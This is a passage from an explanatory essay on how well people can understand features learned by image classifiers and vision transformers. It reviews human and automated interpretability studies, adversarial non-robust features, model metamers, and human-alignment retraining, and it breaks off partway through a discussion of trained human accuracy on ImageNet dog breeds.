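*d* = [*s*(*a*, *H*) − *s*(*a*, *L*)] − [*s*(*b*, *H*) − *s*(*b*, *L*)]

and turns this into a probability of answering correctly:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*αd*))

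The constant *α* controls how strongly *d* affects the probability. Suppose the correct photograph has a similarity of 0.50 to the high set and 0.30 to the low set, while the other photograph has 0.25 and 0.40. Then *d* is 0.20 − (−0.15) = 0.35. If *α* is 6, the probability is 0.89. The unit's score is the average probability over 20 such trials.

The program's scores correlated closely with people's, at 0.98 for the averages of the models in the 2023 study and 0.80 for individual units, where noise in people's answers limits the correlation to about 0.82. The researchers then used the program to find the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in both InceptionV1 and ResNet-50. As predicted, 236 new participants did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores.

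Zimmermann and colleagues used this program to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. The models' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and InceptionV1 scored highest. Research on InceptionV1 may therefore make other networks seem easier to understand than they are.

More accurate models tended to have lower scores, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6, so accuracy accounts for only about 25–30% of the variation between models. For example, one version of ResNet-50 reached 81.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 69.2% for InceptionV1, but its units scored almost as high (0.901 against 0.908). A model with 88.1% accuracy still scored 0.864.

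Most of the difference between models comes from their worst units. The best units scored about 0.95 in nearly every model, but some models had a separate group that scored just above 0.5, the level of guessing. These low-scoring units might represent abstractions that people don't have, or they might mix several ordinary features. We can't tell which from the score, because the images that activate a unit may look unrelated in either case.

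A small test with SAEs suggests that mixing is at least part of the explanation. The units in one ResNet-50 layer averaged 0.854, but SAE features from the same layer averaged up to 0.922. That is about the level of an InceptionV1 layer whose units averaged 0.912, and where SAEs brought no clear improvement. The test covered only these two layers. Wider layers also tended to score higher, which is what we would expect if they mix fewer features, but the correlation was weak.

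### What changes during training?

The 2024 study also followed one ResNet-50 through 100 passes over its training images. The average score of its units jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then fell over the rest of training as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, which already help a little (blue makes a fish more likely, for example), and later replaces them with more complex detectors that are harder to understand. This explanation fits the images that activated some of the units whose scores fell the most, but the researchers didn't test it directly.

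*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports an apparently opposite trend, in which wider and more accurate models tended to have more specialised units, each responding to one thing. It also compared two versions of ResNet-50 and found that the more extensively trained one had learned more specific features, including particular textures of dog fur.

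One of its examples is the Komondor, a dog whose white coat looks like a mop. The less accurate network used a mop-like feature to recognise both Komondors and mops, while the more accurate one had learned a feature specific to the Komondor. Photographs that activate the Komondor feature will probably look more alike, so a measure based on image similarity would rate it highly. But almost anyone could understand the mop-like feature at a glance, whereas people need to know how a Komondor differs from a mop to predict when the Komondor feature will activate in difficult cases. A feature can therefore become more coherent and still be harder for people to learn.

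### When people answer by elimination

Small differences in forced-choice scores are also hard to interpret because people can answer by elimination. If all the weakly activating images show corn and one of the new photographs does too, the other photograph must be the answer.

In the control experiment by Colin and colleagues, people scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 even though they could learn almost nothing from the strongly activating images.

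In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80% with the usual images. Subtracting the baselines measured in the control experiment puts ViT-B/32 ahead, with a gain of about 26 points compared with 23 for ResNet-50. Another reasonable correction is to divide each gain by the largest gain possible, which is 40 points for ResNet-50 (baseline 60%) and 46.4 points for ViT-B/32 (baseline 53.6%). By this measure the two models are almost tied, at 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32.

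The experiment therefore suggests that the original three-point difference means little. It is weaker evidence that the transformer is easier to understand. Colin and colleagues didn't measure baselines for the other seven models, so the rest of the 2023 ranking is also uncertain. The automated score has the same weakness because it also uses the weakly activating images. In the example above, those images contributed 0.10 of the total *d* of 0.35.

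### Pointing to features and describing them

Colin and colleagues avoided this problem by using their localizability and semanticity tasks, introduced earlier, to test six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B are supervised models, which learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models. CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone. ViT-S is smaller than the other five, which are similar in size.

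The researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad classes that cover ImageNet's 1,000 labels. For each photograph and model, they found the three SAE features that contributed most to the model's classification. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image made with MACO, nine natural exemplars and a heatmap for each exemplar. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

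The localizability score compares a participant's click with a heatmap of the new photograph. Let *p* be the share of the heatmap's pixels with values no higher than at the clicked spot, and let *m* be the share with values no higher than the heatmap's average. The score is

- 0.5 × *p*/*m* if *p* is smaller than *m*
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*) otherwise

Suppose a feature responds to a terrier's ear and 70% of the pixels have values at or below the average, so *m* is 0.7. A participant clicks near the edge of the ear, where the value is at least as high as at 94% of the pixels, so *p* is 0.94. The score is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.94 − 0.7)/0.3 = 0.9. A click on the dog's shoulder, where *p* is 0.35, scores 0.25.

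A score of 0.5, which the researchers call the chance level, is what a participant would get by clicking on a spot of average activation. With *m* at 0.7, random clicks would average only 0.4. A participant who always clicks on the main object could also do fairly well without understanding the feature. A similar rule worked in the earlier test with covered photographs.

For semanticity, the researchers gave people's written descriptions two scores.

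- **Plausibility** measures whether a description fits the images. A version of CLIP compares the text with small crops from the nine exemplars, centred on the spot where the feature is most active. Descriptions of unrelated features average 0.19, and the highest scores are about 0.35.
- **Agreement** measures whether different people describe a feature in similar ways. A language model compares the meanings of their descriptions, so "floppy ear" and "hanging ear" would score higher than "floppy ear" and "brown fur".

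Neither score measures whether a description predicts the feature's activation on new images. If a feature responded only to folded ears and everyone wrote "terrier", agreement would be perfect and plausibility would probably be high, even though the description didn't mention the ears.

The table shows the median for each model. Participants rated their confidence in their descriptions from 1 to 5.

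| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3% | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0% | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0% | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6% | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B scored higher than all four foundation models on plausibility, agreement and localizability, where its lead ranged from 6 to 15 percentage points. The smaller ViT-S was only just ahead of CLIP and DINOv3 in localizability, so the main difference is between ViT-B and the foundation models of similar size.

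People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but they were worst at locating them and agreed least about what they were. These results suggest that DINOv2's reputation for interpretable features may come partly from features that only look easy to understand.

### What do the easier models have in common?

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the models that went along with these scores. One was how well the models did at standard tasks. Another was locality, meaning how strongly a feature's activation concentrates in a small part of the image. For a heatmap with *n* pixels, they calculated

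*H* = (√*n* − sum of the values / √(sum of the squared values)) / (√*n* − 1)

A uniform heatmap has an *H* of 0, and one with a single active pixel has an *H* of 1. For example, a four-pixel heatmap with the values 3, 1, 0 and 0 has an *H* of (2 − 4/√10)/1, or about 0.74.

The researchers also measured how closely the models agreed with people about which images are similar. Some of these judgments are coarse comparisons of very different things, for example whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, and others are fine-grained comparisons of similar things, such as two species of butterfly. The table shows the correlations across the six models. THINGS and Levels are two sets of human similarity judgments.

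| Property of the model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation (labelling each pixel) | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping parts of the same object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Locality of activations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse similarity, THINGS | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Coarse similarity, Levels | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

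Locality makes sense as a predictor because a small active area shows people where to look. If a feature is active across half the image, they have to guess what the different parts have in common. DINOv3 fits this explanation, since its training encourages local features and it scored almost 9 points higher than DINOv2 on localizability.

Some of the correlation with locality could come from the scoring. The researchers calculated both locality and localizability from heatmaps. The plausibility score uses crops that may cut off parts of a widespread feature, but using full images instead barely changed the scores. Random clicks score lower on focused heatmaps, which would put models with local features at a disadvantage. Agreement is the most independent of the three measures because it uses only people's descriptions, and it also correlated with locality.

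A bigger reason for caution is that the 2023 study found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activation was and how well people understood it. That study used single units and a task in which location didn't matter, so the findings don't strictly conflict. But if local features are easier to understand in general, people should also understand the more local features within a single model better than the less local ones. Checking this would be a stronger test than comparing six models that differ in many other ways.

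Coarse similarity may matter because people find it easier to understand features that follow the categories they already use. Fine-grained similarity had no consistent relation to any of the scores, with correlations from −0.47 to 0.26. Fine distinctions may still matter, because earlier work cited by Colin and colleagues found that nearly all models agree well with people on fine-grained similarity, and a property that hardly varies between models can't explain differences in their scores.

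### How much can six models show?

Colin and colleagues tested too few models to conclude, as they do, that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs. With six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant on the test they appear to have used. All six correlations with ImageNet accuracy and segmentation are negative and range from −0.48 to −0.77. They may be due to chance, or they may reflect a real decline in interpretability as models improve. The values for ImageNet accuracy are close to the correlation of −0.5 to −0.6 found across 835 models in 2024.

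The evidence for the two predictors has the same weakness. The main analysis includes 27 correlations, so one or two would probably be significant by chance. The correlations with coarse similarity on Levels were no stronger than some of those with segmentation, and they weren't significant either. There also seems to be a reporting error. The study reports its figures as rank correlations, but six models without ties can't produce a rank correlation of 0.84 or 0.91. The nearest possible values are 0.83, 0.89 and 0.94. The figures may be ordinary correlations, which would not change the overall pattern.

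The comparison between models is based on thousands of responses, so it is more reliable than the correlations, but the size of the gap depends on how the heatmaps are made. When the researchers scored the same clicks with heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4. ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The plausibility results were more consistent, with ViT-B scoring above the four foundation models with all six alternative programs for comparing text and images.

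The SAEs also reproduced about 72% of the variation in ViT-B's activations, compared with 90% for SigLIP. If the missing part of ViT-B is harder to understand, the test makes ViT-B look easier to understand than it is. Colin and colleagues point out that this can't explain all the differences in localizability, since ViT-S and ViT-B differed by 5.7 points even though their SAEs were almost equally good.

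They also tested only each model's final representation, which may not be typical of its other layers. The people who rated features for *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found the middle layers hardest to understand. In the 2023 study, people understood the later layers of the two CLIP models much better than the early ones, so CLIP might do worse in a test of the whole network.

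The final layer may also give supervised models an advantage. ViT-B was trained to sort photographs into categories that people had named, and its last features feed directly into that classification, while a foundation model's last features have to serve many other purposes. Training on human labels could therefore explain why ViT-B's features are easier to describe, regardless of which model is more capable.

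### Have foundation models learned superhuman features?

Colin and colleagues suggest that foundation models may perform so well partly because they develop "superhuman" features, which help with the task but make little sense to people. They present this as one possible reading of their results. The suggestion is close to Olah's idea of alien abstractions.

The suggestion fits poorly with their claim that capability and interpretability are unrelated. If superhuman features made models more capable, the most capable models should be the hardest to understand. The negative correlations are weak evidence of this, but individual models don't follow the pattern closely. DINOv3 is among the most capable of the six, yet people located its features about as well as CLIP's. CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP are about equally accurate on ImageNet, but CLIP scored 8 points higher than the other two on localizability.

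Both claims could be true if foundation models learn unfamiliar features because of how they are trained, not because of how well they perform. But a feature with a low score isn't necessarily superhuman. It could respond to a loose mixture of an object and its background, as Colin and colleagues suggest the more widespread features do. To show that a feature is superhuman, researchers would need to find two things that the study didn't test: that the feature helps the model make distinctions people can't make, and that people still can't predict its activation after practice.

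### Which parts of the curve fit these results?

In the curve described earlier, understanding improves until models reach roughly human performance and then declines. These studies give little support to the initial improvement. People understood none of the newer models better than InceptionV1, and the ResNet-50 followed through training became harder to understand long before it reached its final accuracy. However, a partly trained network may differ from a fully trained but weaker one, and the 2023 study started with InceptionV1, so it doesn't test Olah's observation that InceptionV1 is easier to understand than AlexNet. The only clear sign of improvement is that people located ViT-B's features better than those of the smaller ViT-S.

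The evidence for a decline is better, though the decline is shallow. This evidence comes mainly from the 2024 comparison, and the 2026 results are compatible with it. But Hubinger's version of the curve predicts crisp, unfamiliar features, whereas the low scores seem to come at least partly from units that mix features and from features spread across the image. None of the three studies compared breed features with equally crisp everyday ones in the same network, which is the fairer comparison proposed earlier. Colin and colleagues even gave fine distinctions less weight by choosing photographs from 559 broad classes instead of 1,000 narrow ones.

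The prediction about effort remains untested. Participants in the 2026 study finished the whole session in 10 to 13 minutes, and none of the studies let people practise on one feature until they stopped improving.

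## Why do some features resist human understanding?

Some features remain hard to understand even after researchers have separated them from others. There are at least four possible reasons. People may be unable to see the pattern that activates a feature. The network may produce the same activations for images that look nothing alike to people. It may group things by different properties than people do. Or people may see the pattern clearly but have no word for it. New vocabulary can help with the last problem, and practice can probably help people learn an unfamiliar way of grouping things. Neither is likely to reveal patterns that are too faint for the human eye.

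### Patterns that people can't see

Adversarial examples are slightly altered images that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of them exploit patterns that help to classify photographs but that people don't notice.

Suppose the label *y* is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature *f* is useful if the average of *y*·*f*(*x*) over all photographs is above zero, meaning *f* tends to be higher for dogs than for cats. It is robust if the average of *y*·*f*(*x* + *δ*) is still above zero when *δ* is the small change to each photograph that lowers this value the most.

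For example, the most damaging changes to ordinary photographs might lower an ear feature's average from 1.0 to 0.9 and a faint texture's from 0.4 to −0.3. Both features are useful, but only the ear feature is robust. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between them, because it rewards anything that helps to get the label right.

To show that networks learn non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled to people:

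1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. For each training photograph, they picked a target class. A photograph of a dog might get the target "cat".
3. They changed the pixels very slightly, until the classifier answered "cat". To a person, the photograph still showed the same dog.
4. They labelled the altered photograph "cat" and added it to a new training set.
5. They trained a new network on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

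A person who studied the new training set would learn nothing useful about what cats look like, but the new network classified many ordinary photographs correctly. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which merges ImageNet classes into a few broad ones such as "dog".

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 95.3% | 96.6% |
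| Altered, with random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. In the version in the last row, each class has its own fixed wrong label, so all dogs might be labeled as frogs. A network that learned from the visible dogs would answer "frog" for an ordinary dog and score close to zero. The score of 43.7% means that the network often relied on the faint patterns instead, even though the visible ones also predicted the training labels.

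### Objections to the experiment

The small changes might also add faint traces of visible features, such as a hint of a cat's outline. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. With random labels, it scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs, so visible features can explain part of the 63.3%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that figure seems to be for Restricted ImageNet.) With fixed wrong labels, it scored 6.8%, which is below chance, so the 43.7% is safer evidence for non-robust features.

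Some adversarial examples are malfunctions. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) altered photographs in ways that fooled one network but not ten others trained in the same way. The alterations fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard alterations. A network trained on the altered photographs with fixed wrong labels scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs, compared with 23.7% with standard alterations.

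Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. That is fair, but Nakkiran's result still matters for interpretability because it shows that an invisible change that fools a network isn't by itself evidence that the network has learned a meaningful invisible pattern.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the original result and concluded that the two kinds of adversarial example probably lie on a continuum. When they randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial images, standard ones kept their wrong label about 95% of the time, while about 86% of those designed to fool only one network went back to the right label. So the patterns in standard adversarial examples are fairly stable under random changes, even though a tiny targeted change can create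 or remove them.

Some kinds of network may use these patterns less than others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, made images that contained mainly the non-robust features of a classifier trained on labels. A new network trained on these images and their labels reached 64.5% of the accuracy it would have reached with ordinary photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. A diffusion model, which learns by restoring noisy images, reached only 14.1%. With images made from robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%.

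Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. If so, foundation models that learn without labels, such as DINOv2, may not use the same invisible patterns as ordinary classifiers. But they may have their own, since Li and colleagues also found that adversarial examples made for models trained one way rarely fool models trained another way.

A feature is non-robust if small changes to an image can reverse what the feature indicates, whether or not people can see the feature. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. People could understand such a feature on ordinary photographs and still be surprised when an invisible change activates it. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that networks can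 learn from differences people don't notice, but not that every non-robust feature is invisible.

### What robust training changes

Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features. At each step, a program looks for the small change that makes the network's answer worst, and the network then learns from the altered photograph with its correct label. If *L* measures how wrong the answer is, training minimises the average of

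max over *δ* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*)

instead of the average of *L*(*x*, *y*). A feature that a small change can reverse is then of little use.

Training a network to resist small changes to its input lowers its accuracy. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76.2% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. A version trained against small changes reaches 70.4%, and one trained against changes three times as large reaches 62.8%. The ordinary network is right on 5,002 photographs that the network trained against the smaller changes gets wrong, while the reverse is true for 2,140.

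Zhang and colleagues argue that on those 2,140 photographs, invisible patterns actively mislead the ordinary network. When they removed fine detail from the photographs, its accuracy rose from 0% to 31.8%. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they had selected photographs that the network got wrong, so no change could have lowered its score. Many of these photographs may be borderline cases. Cropping 2% from the edges moved about a third of them out of the group and a similar number of others in, as one would expect of borderline cases.

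Patterns that people can't see can also help networks classify medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the experiment with random wrong labels on five sets of medical images. On one set of tissue images, a network trained only on non-robust features scored 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing. A network trained normally scored 88.6% and a robust one 76.1%. But when the researchers degraded the test images with blur, noise and similar changes, the normal network fell to 24.9% and the robust one to 45.8%. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so we can't conclude much from them about what a pathologist could see at full resolution.

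Robust training reduces a network's reliance on invisible patterns but doesn't make them easier to understand. Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on these patterns, no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They also warn that methods that force explanations to look natural, such as the penalties used in feature visualization, can hide the patterns.

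### Different images with the same activations

A feature can also be hard to understand because of what it ignores. In colour vision, for example, a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light because both have the same effect on the eye's colour receptors. Vision scientists call such pairs metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created metamers for neural networks.

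Feather and colleagues record all of a network's activations at one stage when it processes a photograph. They then start from an image of random noise and adjust its pixels by gradient descent to bring its activations at that stage as close as possible to the photograph's. Feature visualization, by contrast, maximises a single activation. They left out the usual penalties for unnatural images because these would hide any differences between the network and people.

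Very different images can match because networks discard information. Suppose a stage adds two pixel values. The pairs (3, 5) and (8, 0) both give 8, and later stages receive only the 8, so the network will give both pairs the same label. Real networks discard information in more complicated ways.

Separating mixed features does not solve this problem. An SAE takes only activations as input, so it finds the same features in any two images with the same activations. Suppose a late stage has a direction for folded ears, and the program makes a metamer of a terrier photograph at that stage. The folded-ear feature will be as active for the metamer as for the photograph, even if people see no ear in the metamer.

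Feather and colleagues tested ten networks, five of them trained on larger datasets than ImageNet. About 20 people took part in each experiment. They briefly saw a photograph or a metamer and chose one of 16 categories, so guessing would score about 6%. People recognised metamers from early stages, which closely resembled the photographs. Recognition then fell from stage to stage and was near chance at the last one. Many late metamers look like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern. The networks classified these images as accurately as the originals.

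Four networks trained without labels gave similar results, so category labels are not the cause. Training on images with altered textures makes networks rely more on shape, but metamers from networks trained this way were just as hard to recognise, so a preference for texture over shape is not the cause either.

People recognised metamers from all five adversarially trained networks more easily than those from an ordinary network, though less easily than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, yet people recognised the metamers of one much better. That version smooths its activations before it discards positions, which stops fine detail from turning into false coarse patterns.

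### Are metamers signs of alien abstractions?

Late metamers seem to reflect features specific to individual networks, rather than real properties of images that people can't perceive. If these were real properties, other good networks should have learned them too. Feather and colleagues tested this by showing each network's metamers to the others. The other networks mostly failed to recognise late metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 network stages, the metamers that people recognised poorly were also the ones that other networks recognised poorly.

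Much of the mismatch between network features and human perception seems to come from quirks of individual networks. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this view with metamers, which are different images that produce matching activations in a network. Metamers matched to the late layers of a single network remained unrecognisable, but those matched to several networks at once could look natural. Matching several networks apparently removes most of what is peculiar to each.

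Shared features also seem closer to biological vision. In the comparison of 162 vision models described earlier, Mahner and colleagues found that models with more widely shared dimensions better predicted activity in a visual area of the macaque brain (a correlation of 0.74). *Universal dimensions of visual representation* examined more than 200,000 dimensions and found some that very different networks share, including dimensions for high-level properties of objects.

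The search method also affects which metamers are found. A network can have an enormous number of metamers for one photograph, and a search that starts from noise finds only some of them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searched differently for images with matching activations. For late layers of an ordinary network, it found images that differed more from the original photographs than metamers do, yet other networks recognised them far more accurately. The noise-like metamers therefore show that some of the images a network treats as equivalent are unrecognisable, but not that most of them are.

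How much this matters depends on what people want to predict. Someone who thinks a feature detects folded ears may predict its activation on ordinary photographs very well, because noise-like metamers hardly ever occur among them. The same description could fail badly on unusual or deliberately constructed images. People would never discover the error by looking at natural exemplars, because those are all real photographs.

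### Grouping things by other properties

People and networks can also give things the same labels but group them differently. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared the two on a task of picking the odd one out of three images. They used 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects. For VGG-16, they measured the similarity of each pair of images by taking the dot product of their activations just before the final classification, then chose the image that was not in the most similar pair. They did this for 20 million sets of three.

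The researchers then looked for a small number of dimensions that could explain the choices. Each image gets a value of zero or more on each dimension, and two images are similar if they have high values on the same dimensions. Sixty-eight dimensions were enough for the human choices and 70 for the network's.

A simplified example has two dimensions, "animal" and "green", and images of a lizard, a dog and a leaf. The similarity between two images is the sum of the products of their values on each dimension.

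| Image | Person: animal, green | Network: animal, green |
|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Dog | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Leaf | 0, 1 | 0, 3 |

For the person, the similarity between the lizard and the dog is 3 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 9, and between the lizard and the leaf it is 1, so the leaf is the odd one out. For the network, these similarities are 1 and 9, so the dog is the odd one out. The person and the network use the same two properties but weight them differently.

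Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people and which from the network, judged whether each was mainly about meaning, appearance or both. The human dimensions were mostly about meaning, such as whether something is food. Many more of the network's dimensions were about appearance, such as roundness or colour, or about both. Four other networks showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in CLIP.

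These differences don't necessarily make a feature hard to understand, since anyone can grasp "round" or "green". The greater danger is mistaking a feature for a familiar concept that it only resembles. One dimension of VGG-16 seemed to represent animals, but its value was very low for some images of animals and high for some images of cages, mesh and natural objects. Another seemed to represent string but also included other objects, perhaps because they were thin and curved.

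Standard interpretability tools, such as heatmaps and generated images, had not exposed these errors and generally seemed to confirm the names people had given the network's dimensions. The researchers found the mismatch only when they looked for images that scored high on the human dimension and low on the network's, or the reverse. This kind of search is a useful check on any feature with a plausible name.

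The results may exaggerate how differently people and networks see. When people are asked which of three objects doesn't belong, they naturally think about what the objects are for. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people may rely more on appearance when they simply recognise an object.

### Retraining models on human judgments

One remedy is to change how the model groups things. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) first adjusted a foundation model to imitate people's odd-one-out choices. It predicted 61.7% of new choices correctly, and the best possible score is about 66.7% because people disagree with each other. The researchers then used the adjusted model to judge a large number of ImageNet triplets, creating a dataset called AligNet, and trained other models to match these judgments.

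The models were tested on new human choices at three levels. Coarse triplets contain very different things, fine triplets contain similar things from one category, and boundary triplets test where one category ends and another begins. Guessing would score 33%.

| Level | Before retraining | After retraining | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
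| Category boundary | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

The human benchmark reflects how consistently people answer. Models can exceed it because the correct answer is the one most people chose, and individuals often disagree with the majority.

The largest gains were at the coarse level. Before retraining, a standard vision transformer represented lizards much like some plants and fruits, which have similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Afterwards, it represented lizards more like other animals. Gains at the fine level were smaller, and DINOv1, an earlier relative of DINOv2, scored 62.9% before and after retraining.

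When the models had only one labelled example per class, retraining improved their accuracy in 32 of 40 tests. On a set of cat and dog breeds, DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate. So a model can become more human-like in its broad categories and still distinguish breeds.

The study didn't test whether retraining makes individual features easier for people to understand. It plausibly does, because coarse agreement with people was correlated with interpretability in the six models that Colin and colleagues tested. They suggest training on odd-one-out judgments for this reason. But retraining produces a different model and doesn't explain the original one. It could also be unsuitable for breed features, because the judgments come from ordinary people, who may overlook the differences that make those features valuable.

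### Patterns without names

People can sometimes recognise a pattern that they can't describe in a few words. The shimmering light under rippling water is one example, and the exact way a terrier's ear folds may be another. A person might sort such ears correctly but write only "dog's ear" when asked to describe a feature that detects them.

Tests that compare features with a fixed list of concepts, such as *Network Dissection*, will miss such patterns. Free-form descriptions don't rely on a fixed list, but they still depend on the words people know and think of.

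Colin and colleagues asked people to locate foundation models' features in new photographs and to describe them, which can help to separate seeing from naming. People could locate some features that they couldn't describe well, and could describe others that they couldn't locate. The first group may be visible patterns without names, though a correct click doesn't prove that someone saw the pattern itself.

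Across the six models, however, people's ability to locate features correlated strongly with how well their descriptions fitted (0.84) and how much they agreed (0.82). If a lack of words were the main problem in some models, we would expect people to locate those models' features well but describe them badly. The results don't show this, although six models are too few to rule it out.

Training with text also did not clearly make features easier to name. Among the four foundation models, people's descriptions fitted CLIP's features best and SigLIP's worst, although both models learned from captions. A model can apparently learn from language without its features matching words people would use.

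When a feature has no name, it is often easy to describe with a phrase. In the study of vision transformer circuits described earlier, one feature represented the narrow space between two objects. English has no common word for that, but anyone can understand the phrase. Where no phrase is precise enough, researchers can invent a name and define it with examples, including similar images that don't activate the feature. The name would help only people who have learned to recognise the pattern, so people probably need both vocabulary and practice to understand subtle breed cues.

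### Which obstacles can people overcome?

Researchers could find out which obstacle applies to a feature by showing people pairs of images that differ only in the pattern of interest and activate the feature to different degrees. If people can't tell the images apart even side by side, they can't see the pattern. If they can tell them apart but can't predict which activates the feature more, they may need practice. If they predict correctly on new images but can't explain how, they lack the words to describe the pattern.

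If people can't see a pattern even when they compare images side by side, the limit is in human vision, and more practice with the same images is unlikely to help much. A program could amplify a faint pattern, as an oscilloscope makes ultrasound visible, but people may still not understand it. When Li and colleagues generated images from non-robust features alone, the results looked like noise. People might learn to predict what the network will do from an amplified pattern without ever connecting the pattern to anything they know about, say, dogs.

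Metamers present a different obstacle, because people can see the images but may have no general rule to learn. They could memorise that one network classifies a particular patch of noise as a dog, but this would tell them little about other patches or other networks. Changing how networks are trained looks more promising than teaching people to recognise these images.

Unfamiliar ways of grouping objects are easier to learn. Most people can sort objects by colour or shape when asked, even if they would normally sort them by meaning. To learn a network's category, they need examples that show where it differs from the familiar one, such as a cage that scores high on an "animal" dimension. Learning the category is harder when it combines many weak cues, because people have to learn how much each one counts.

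A single breed feature could present several of these obstacles. The Norfolk terrier detector imagined earlier might respond to the visible fold of the ear, to a slight difference in its angle that has no common name, and to a texture too faint for people to see. With practice, people could learn to use the fold and the angle. They might then predict the feature's activation on most photographs but make errors on those where it depends mainly on the texture.

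## How much must a person learn to tell dog breeds apart?

A motivated person can learn most of ImageNet's dog breeds in a few weeks, but probably not well enough to match a good classifier. In the largest test of trained people, five researchers studied ImageNet's classes for about nine weeks and then labelled roughly 80% of the dog photographs correctly. The best classifier they tested scored about 92%. Dog-show judges spend decades on a few breeds and may come to see those dogs differently from beginners, though psychologists disagree about this. Learning the breeds also doesn't teach a person which cues a network uses.

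### The first test of trained people

The best-known figure for human accuracy on ImageNet comes from Russakovsky and colleagues in 2014. Their web page showed a photograph beside a list of the 1,000 classes, with 13 example images for each class. A person picked five classes and was counted correct if the right one was among them. Untrained people found this extremely hard, often because they didn't know a class existed, so the researchers relied on two people who had practised.

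| | Practice images | Test images | Person's error | InceptionV1's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 500 | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second annotator | 100 | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |

The annotators labelled about one image per minute, so the first practised for about eight hours and the second for less than two. The extra practice probably helped, but we can't tell from the table how much, because the annotators were different people. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right class in the list, which has little to do with visual skill.

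The first annotator made fewer errors than InceptionV1 overall but did worse at telling similar animals apart. Fine distinctions among animals such as dogs, monkeys and birds caused 28 of the annotator's errors (37%), compared with 7 of the network's (7%). The annotator needed several minutes of concentration to identify some breeds. The scoring also understated the difficulty, because someone who couldn't tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier could pick both.

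A few errors came from having too few examples. If all 13 pictures of a kelpie show a black dog, a person may wrongly conclude that a brown dog can't be a kelpie.

### Nine weeks of training

*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* used a stricter test that allowed only one guess per photograph. A guess counted as correct if it named anything reviewers had judged to be in the picture. All five labellers were co-authors, because it was hard to persuade anyone else to learn 1,000 classes and label thousands of images.

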